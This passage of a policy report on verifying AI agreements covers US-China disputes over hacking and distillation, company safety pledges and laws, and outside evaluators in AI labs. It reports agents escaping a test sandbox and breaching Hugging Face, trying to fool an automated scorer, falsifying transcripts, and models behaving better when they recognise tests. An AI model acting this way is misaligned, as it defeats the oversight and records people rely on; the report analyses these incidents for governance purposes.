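Governments may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, but publishing it could reveal how they got it. If they withhold it, Beijing can dismiss the charge as unproven. This is the transparency–security trade-off with the roles changed, since here the Verifier has secrets to protect. A joint accusation by several governments carries more political weight, but it adds less evidence than it seems to if they all rely on the same intelligence.

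The 2015 agreement gave the United States and China no shared evidence, unlike at Votkinsk, where American and Soviet officials could argue over a railcar that both could see. Through the agreement's dialogue, officials could review whether each government had answered requests for help, but not decide who had hacked whom. Attribution was still useful to Washington, which could bring charges or impose tariffs without Beijing's consent. It was much less useful for sustaining an agreement, because China could treat each penalty as an unprovoked attack. If China did comply, it also had no way to prove it, since a month without detected hacking might mean restraint or better concealment.

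Chinese hackers may be getting better at hiding. Lawfare describes an April 2026 warning from British and other authorities that many of them have switched to networks of hijacked smart devices, which makes defenders' work harder.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

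Both companies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House did the same in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

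On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models since late 2024 (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The agencies said the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. Even if the inference is right, awareness falls short of the knowing support that the 2015 promise forbids.

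China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as common practice, said that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. In its replies about hacking, Beijing never claimed a right to steal trade secrets, but it openly defends distillation, so the two governments disagree about the norm as well as the facts.

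Some facts are easier to establish than in a hacking case, because American companies keep records of how customers use their models. Those records can show suspicious patterns of use, but not what a Chinese developer later put into its training data or how much that data helped. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation. Settling the question would require access to the company's training records, which no agreement provides.

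While Washington and Beijing discussed a channel for reporting AI incidents, American companies were already adding safeguards against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said these safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres abroad. Neither measure requires Beijing to accept the accusation that Chinese companies have distilled American models. But the licensing rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have done so, and a company that stopped would still be subject to it.

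## Company safety pledges since 2023 and the laws that followed

The 2015 hacking agreement covered what two governments would do, but most explicit AI safety commitments since 2023 have come from the companies that build the models, usually at a government's request. Companies can make these promises without a treaty or a vote, and can drop them almost as easily.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

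In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, beginning with red-teaming, in which insiders and outside experts attack a model to look for dangerous abilities. The companies also agreed to share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They would label AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on every significant new model, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

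Where the July 2023 pledge mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means at the time of release, the pledge would never require a company that always trails the leader to test its models. If it means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every later flagship. The September version referred instead to each company's own most advanced model.

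Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The text set no penalty for breaking the commitments. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but no one was responsible for deciding when that had happened.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made the more demanding Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses its models and at what point a severe risk becomes intolerable. MLex (2025) quotes the strictest clause, a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risk below its threshold. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

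Each company set its own thresholds, and no inspector would check whether a model had crossed one. Governments were already struggling to get voluntary access to models. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

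Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed at Seoul, though the British government added more Chinese companies to the list in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed separate commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research.

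Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that some of the wording in the Chinese companies' pledges matches the Seoul text exactly and thinks Seoul directly inspired it. But the Chinese companies did not adopt Seoul's central idea, the red lines that a developer promises not to cross. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to appear to overregulate an industry it was counting on for growth.

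The Chinese pledges have more government backing than the Western ones. China's industry ministry guides the alliance and oversees CAICT, the think tank that announced the commitments. CAICT also tests models and invites companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, describes CAICT's security tests of 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also reports CAICT's observation that foreign evaluations emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

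### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 statements taken from the text. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every statement that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had fulfilled, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and statement. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

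"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their publicly disclosed behaviour met the commitments they had signed. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple scored 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45.

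A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because the scores measure disclosure and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The scores are hardest to interpret for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The study also gives 22.9 per cent, but the average could be at most 20.8 if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) A company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief, so it has a legitimate reason to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues still think many companies could disclose more, because each of the three statements on weight security was met by at least one company.

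High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so without promising to, because it is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, so that outsiders can judge whether the promise changed anything.

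Outsiders sometimes cannot check even a precise pledge. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that it never received that share. He relied on people who knew the team's work, because no outsider could measure how OpenAI divided its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites his report among several examples of leading developers lowering their safety standards. It argues that even well-meaning companies face competitive pressure to lower them when nobody verifies the rules.

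### Late reports and missing frameworks

The Seoul commitments set a deadline, the Paris summit, which made it easier to see who had missed it. xAI had only a draft framework by then. It said a final version would follow within three months, but took about six.

Reports on individual models also came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said the first release had been experimental. Companies had promised in the White House text to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", but the text did not define a release. Chayes and Chayes expected this sort of ambiguity to cause disputes. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report the following month.

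Some signatories had not published a framework by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, found none from Mistral or Z.ai, two years after both had signed at Seoul. It also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

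Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators of safety practice. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta had met two thirds of the White House statements in the earlier study, so a company can keep its own promises fairly well and still fall far short of what these experts consider adequate.

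The index is not neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

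Its findings about testing depend less on which standard an expert applies. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to embed evaluators, who might help fill this gap. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A dangerous model could do harm during such a period, especially if it helps write the company's software.

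Chinese developers publish less about their safety tests. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading developers in China had reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year. The other five may have tested privately, since Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* describes a government registration process that involves tests for content and discrimination. But a foreign government can learn little from that registration about whether a Chinese model could help someone build a biological weapon.

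### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set the safeguards required at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, until the safeguards caught up. The company could lose its place among the leading developers by keeping this promise, which did not depend on what rivals did except in extreme emergencies.

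Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, and to some extent they did. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit asked every signatory for one. But in October 2024 Anthropic made its own policy more flexible, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world.

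Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy instead provides for regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged it the most detailed framework in the industry.

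Its critics reply that a promise that gives way to competition fails just when it matters. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned their promises to stop. If each company may relax its rules because another has done so, the least careful company effectively decides for all of them. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, complained that companies were backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

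Anthropic is probably right that stopping alone would have achieved little, and nobody had offered to stop with it. But its competitors were already racing when it made the promise in 2023. Since then, the hope that others would accept the same limits had failed. That hope was a smaller version of the convergence that Western governments had expected of China. The policy had no terms for what to do if others did not accept the limits, except that Anthropic could rewrite it.

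Anthropic was also able to drop the promise without breaching it, because a company can amend its own policy whenever its leadership agrees. Even an outside monitor with perfect access would have found no violation. By contrast, a state that wanted to leave the INF Treaty had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had forced it to withdraw.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute, this was on the condition that well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on identical, verifiable terms. Neither company offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. The proposal replaced a promise that the companies could have kept alone, and it depends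 on verification that nobody has yet built.

### From pledges to legal duties

California was the first American state to turn such pledges into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report with each new frontier model.

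They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that these incidents include the theft of model weights and loss of control. The law protects employees who report dangers, which matters because they may be the only people who can see a breach. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

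SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company decide what to put in it. A developer may drop a promise to pause if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law may encourage companies to promise less, since they can now be fined for breaking a commitment, whereas before they risked only embarrassment.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required them only when a model could also act on its own over long periods. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model, but it could not take the case to court because only the Attorney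 General can seek the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, closer to California's law.

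Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028 to check whether developers do what they have published, a requirement that California and New York lack. How much the audits add will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' current external testing is less independent when the developer pays for it.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal policy still relies on developers' consent. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to design a scheme in which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the September White House accord is also voluntary.

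### The European Union's powers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also test and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties there.

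A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show compliance with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators should get enough time and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip this step if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act.

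Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could shut a Chinese developer out of the European market, but it could not recall copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

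The size of the fine matters a great deal. In the earlier calculation, suppose that a fine F is the only consequence of getting caught, so that P = T − F. A company that does not hold the norm will then comply only if:

p × F ≥ T − R

Suppose a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of 20 billion dollars or euros would gain 100 million by skipping a month of tests. A single Californian fine of 1 million would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would be 600 million, which would deter it if it expected at least a one-in-six chance of being caught and fined in full. In practice, a Californian case would also bring bad publicity and might cover several violations, and regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. But the gap between the fines is so large that SB 53 probably does more by making companies publish information than by threatening fines.

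At the end of 2026, there was little enforcement by which to judge these laws. The Commission's powers were only a few months old, New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. NDTV describes the measure as a ban on releasing Anthropic's Mythos model to foreigners and reports that the administration lifted it on 30 June. This was the most forceful action of 2026 against a released model, and it was unrelated to any broken pledge. It shows that a government can stop a model quickly when it has the legal power to do so. Anthropic had just published more about its safety practices than any of its main rivals, but this did not prevent the suspension.

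## Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

In early 2026, most of what outsiders knew about safety inside AI companies came from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes its chief executive conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Two sets of incidents that summer suggested that a company may also not know what its own models have done.

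In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

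Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in the models, and later backed away from that explanation.

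### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI admits that an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

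This looks more like the lack of capacity that Chayes and Chayes describe than like defiance. A rule requiring OpenAI to report dangerous incidents promptly would have achieved little in June, because the people who would have reported the incident did not understand what was happening.

Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an outside account on the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer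 worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also describes this motive, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts of their actions. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, but they raise a problem that arms inspectors never faced with missiles, because an AI agent can alter the records used to inspect it.

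OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts that it had selected. It then invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much fuller set of about 1,300. To see whether anything important was missing, the investigators did a spot check much like those under New START. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

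The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They had to request data rather than retrieve it themselves. They received far more than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

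The largest gap was in what the investigation covered. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about matters such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators could therefore confirm the scale of the attack, but the public can rely only on OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on the warning signs in May and whether the new safeguards work.

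METR wants outsiders to have more access for a full inquiry. They would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the Attorney General's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If that figure is roughly right, the six days spent on one incident covered a small part of the problem.

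### The proposal to embed evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a standing arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in July could do catastrophic damage. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

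Embedded evaluators would be independent assessors with continuing access to a company, like an employee's. Amodei names METR as an example. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help judge how its models behave. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they would not have to wait for a release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

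Embedding evaluators is the first of three steps the essay proposes, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. The essay links its goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees of AI companies. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access.

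Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only report its findings. An embedded evaluator makes a breach easier to detect, but the company faces consequences only if customers, investors, courts or governments respond.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It extended the promise of outside checks from two companies to six, all American, but an auditor may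 see much less than someone with an employee's access.

Amodei came to want legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace the most advanced work more generally.

### What was in place by December 2026

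Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a source who said Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations.

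The six independent evaluators at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share such details when a question really depends on them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

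Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may publicly judge whether the removals were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews only the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs permission to publish.

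OpenAI had earlier tried embedded evaluation with one researcher each from METR and Redwood. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

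On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is looking at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests for gaps, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models as they train.

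| Arrangement | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Main model unavailable; safeguards out of scope | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed terms |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Escorts; company devices that stayed on site | Broad summary only; no right to disclose redactions |
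| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and data; approved staff | Redactions of confidential material, whose effect Apollo may explain |

The November terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who want to report a problem. OpenAI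 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

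Critics give too little credit to one of Apollo's terms. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal, though not the information itself, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The refusal can then serve as evidence, much as Syria's obstruction of chemical weapons inspectors did.

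### Independence and payment

The companies choose their evaluators and can decide whether to invite them back. METR takes no fees from AI companies and is funded by donations, but it accepts free access to models. During its six days on the Hugging Face case, the team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. An evaluator that depends on such access may hesitate to publish something that would end it. Statutory audits like those planned in Illinois could reduce this dependence if someone other than the company chose the auditor.

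METR seems, from its record, to have resisted the pressure so far. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and assessed both the redactions and the argument. In May METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on AI that speeds up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample, the questions and the framing were too weak to reveal much about the risk.

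METR published a more awkward finding on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for slower AI development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. No outsider could have reached this estimate from published material alone. METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, under an arrangement that began before the embedded programme.

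Readers cannot check it either, because Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this limitation. He argues that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is the transparency–security trade-off inside a single company. An embedded evaluator eases it by letting one trusted group see the evidence privately, but the public must then trust that group. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American nonprofit selected by an American company, and a foreign government would need some way to test a model without learning its secrets.

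### Which model, in which setting

Even a fully independent evaluator with good access may test the wrong version of a model. When METR's predecessor examined an early version of GPT-4, it warned that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version and further training by the evaluator, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Developers keep changing a model after it is tested, and an outsider who uses it over the internet cannot easily tell whether it is the version that was tested.

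The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. An evaluator who tested only the public product could therefore have accurately reported that the model rarely did this, and missed the danger inside the company. The main model in the July attack was never meant for release, so pre-release tests would not have covered it. These gaps in outside testing are the strongest argument for placing evaluators inside companies.

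### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. In one OpenAI training run that the company studied with Apollo Research, the rate of such recognition rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, gave signs of recognising a test about 13 per cent of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, bad behaviour increased in some cases, although the model still did at least as well as its predecessors.

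A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate m when it does not recognise a test and never when it does, and that it recognises a share r of the tests. Evaluators will then measure:

(1 − r) × m

If m is 1 per cent and r is 20.6 per cent, evaluators will measure 0.79 per cent, which is a tolerable error. If r is 95 per cent, they will measure 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of the true rate. Sonnet 4.5's 13 per cent counts only the cases in which the model revealed that it recognised the test, so the true share may have been higher. The calculation also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. If it recognises tests for serious misbehaviour more easily, evaluators will underestimate serious misbehaviour the most.

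Evaluators inside a company can partly avoid this problem by studying records of ordinary work, which the model has less reason to mistake for a test. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Checking such a claim still requires complete records, and the July agents had tampered with some of theirs.

### A threshold that depends on the scoring

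Many safety commitments take effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability. One common measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR published time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

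If a developer had promised to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model's horizon passed 40 hours (about one working week), GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well under the limit on one scoring and at more than six times the limit on another. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, or roughly four and a half doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, for example, the choice of scoring rule would change when the promise took effect by about a year and a half.

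Either rule can be reasonable. A customer who wants work done properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control might count it as success, because a model that finds an unauthorised route to a high score may be showing the ability the commitment is meant to guard against. In July, agents attacked another company's computers while looking for such a route.

A capability threshold is incomplete unless the parties also agree on who runs the test, which tasks it includes, and how to score cheating. If they wait until the result is known, the developer will have a strong reason to prefer whichever rule keeps its model under the threshold, and a rival will have a strong reason to suspect it of doing so. The American and Soviet governments argued for years over how to measure underground explosions, even though they agreed on what a kiloton was. One cautious solution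 is to treat the threshold as crossed when any of the agreed scoring rules puts the model over it. This would sometimes hold back a harmless model, so a developer is unlikely to accept it unless its competitors do too.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

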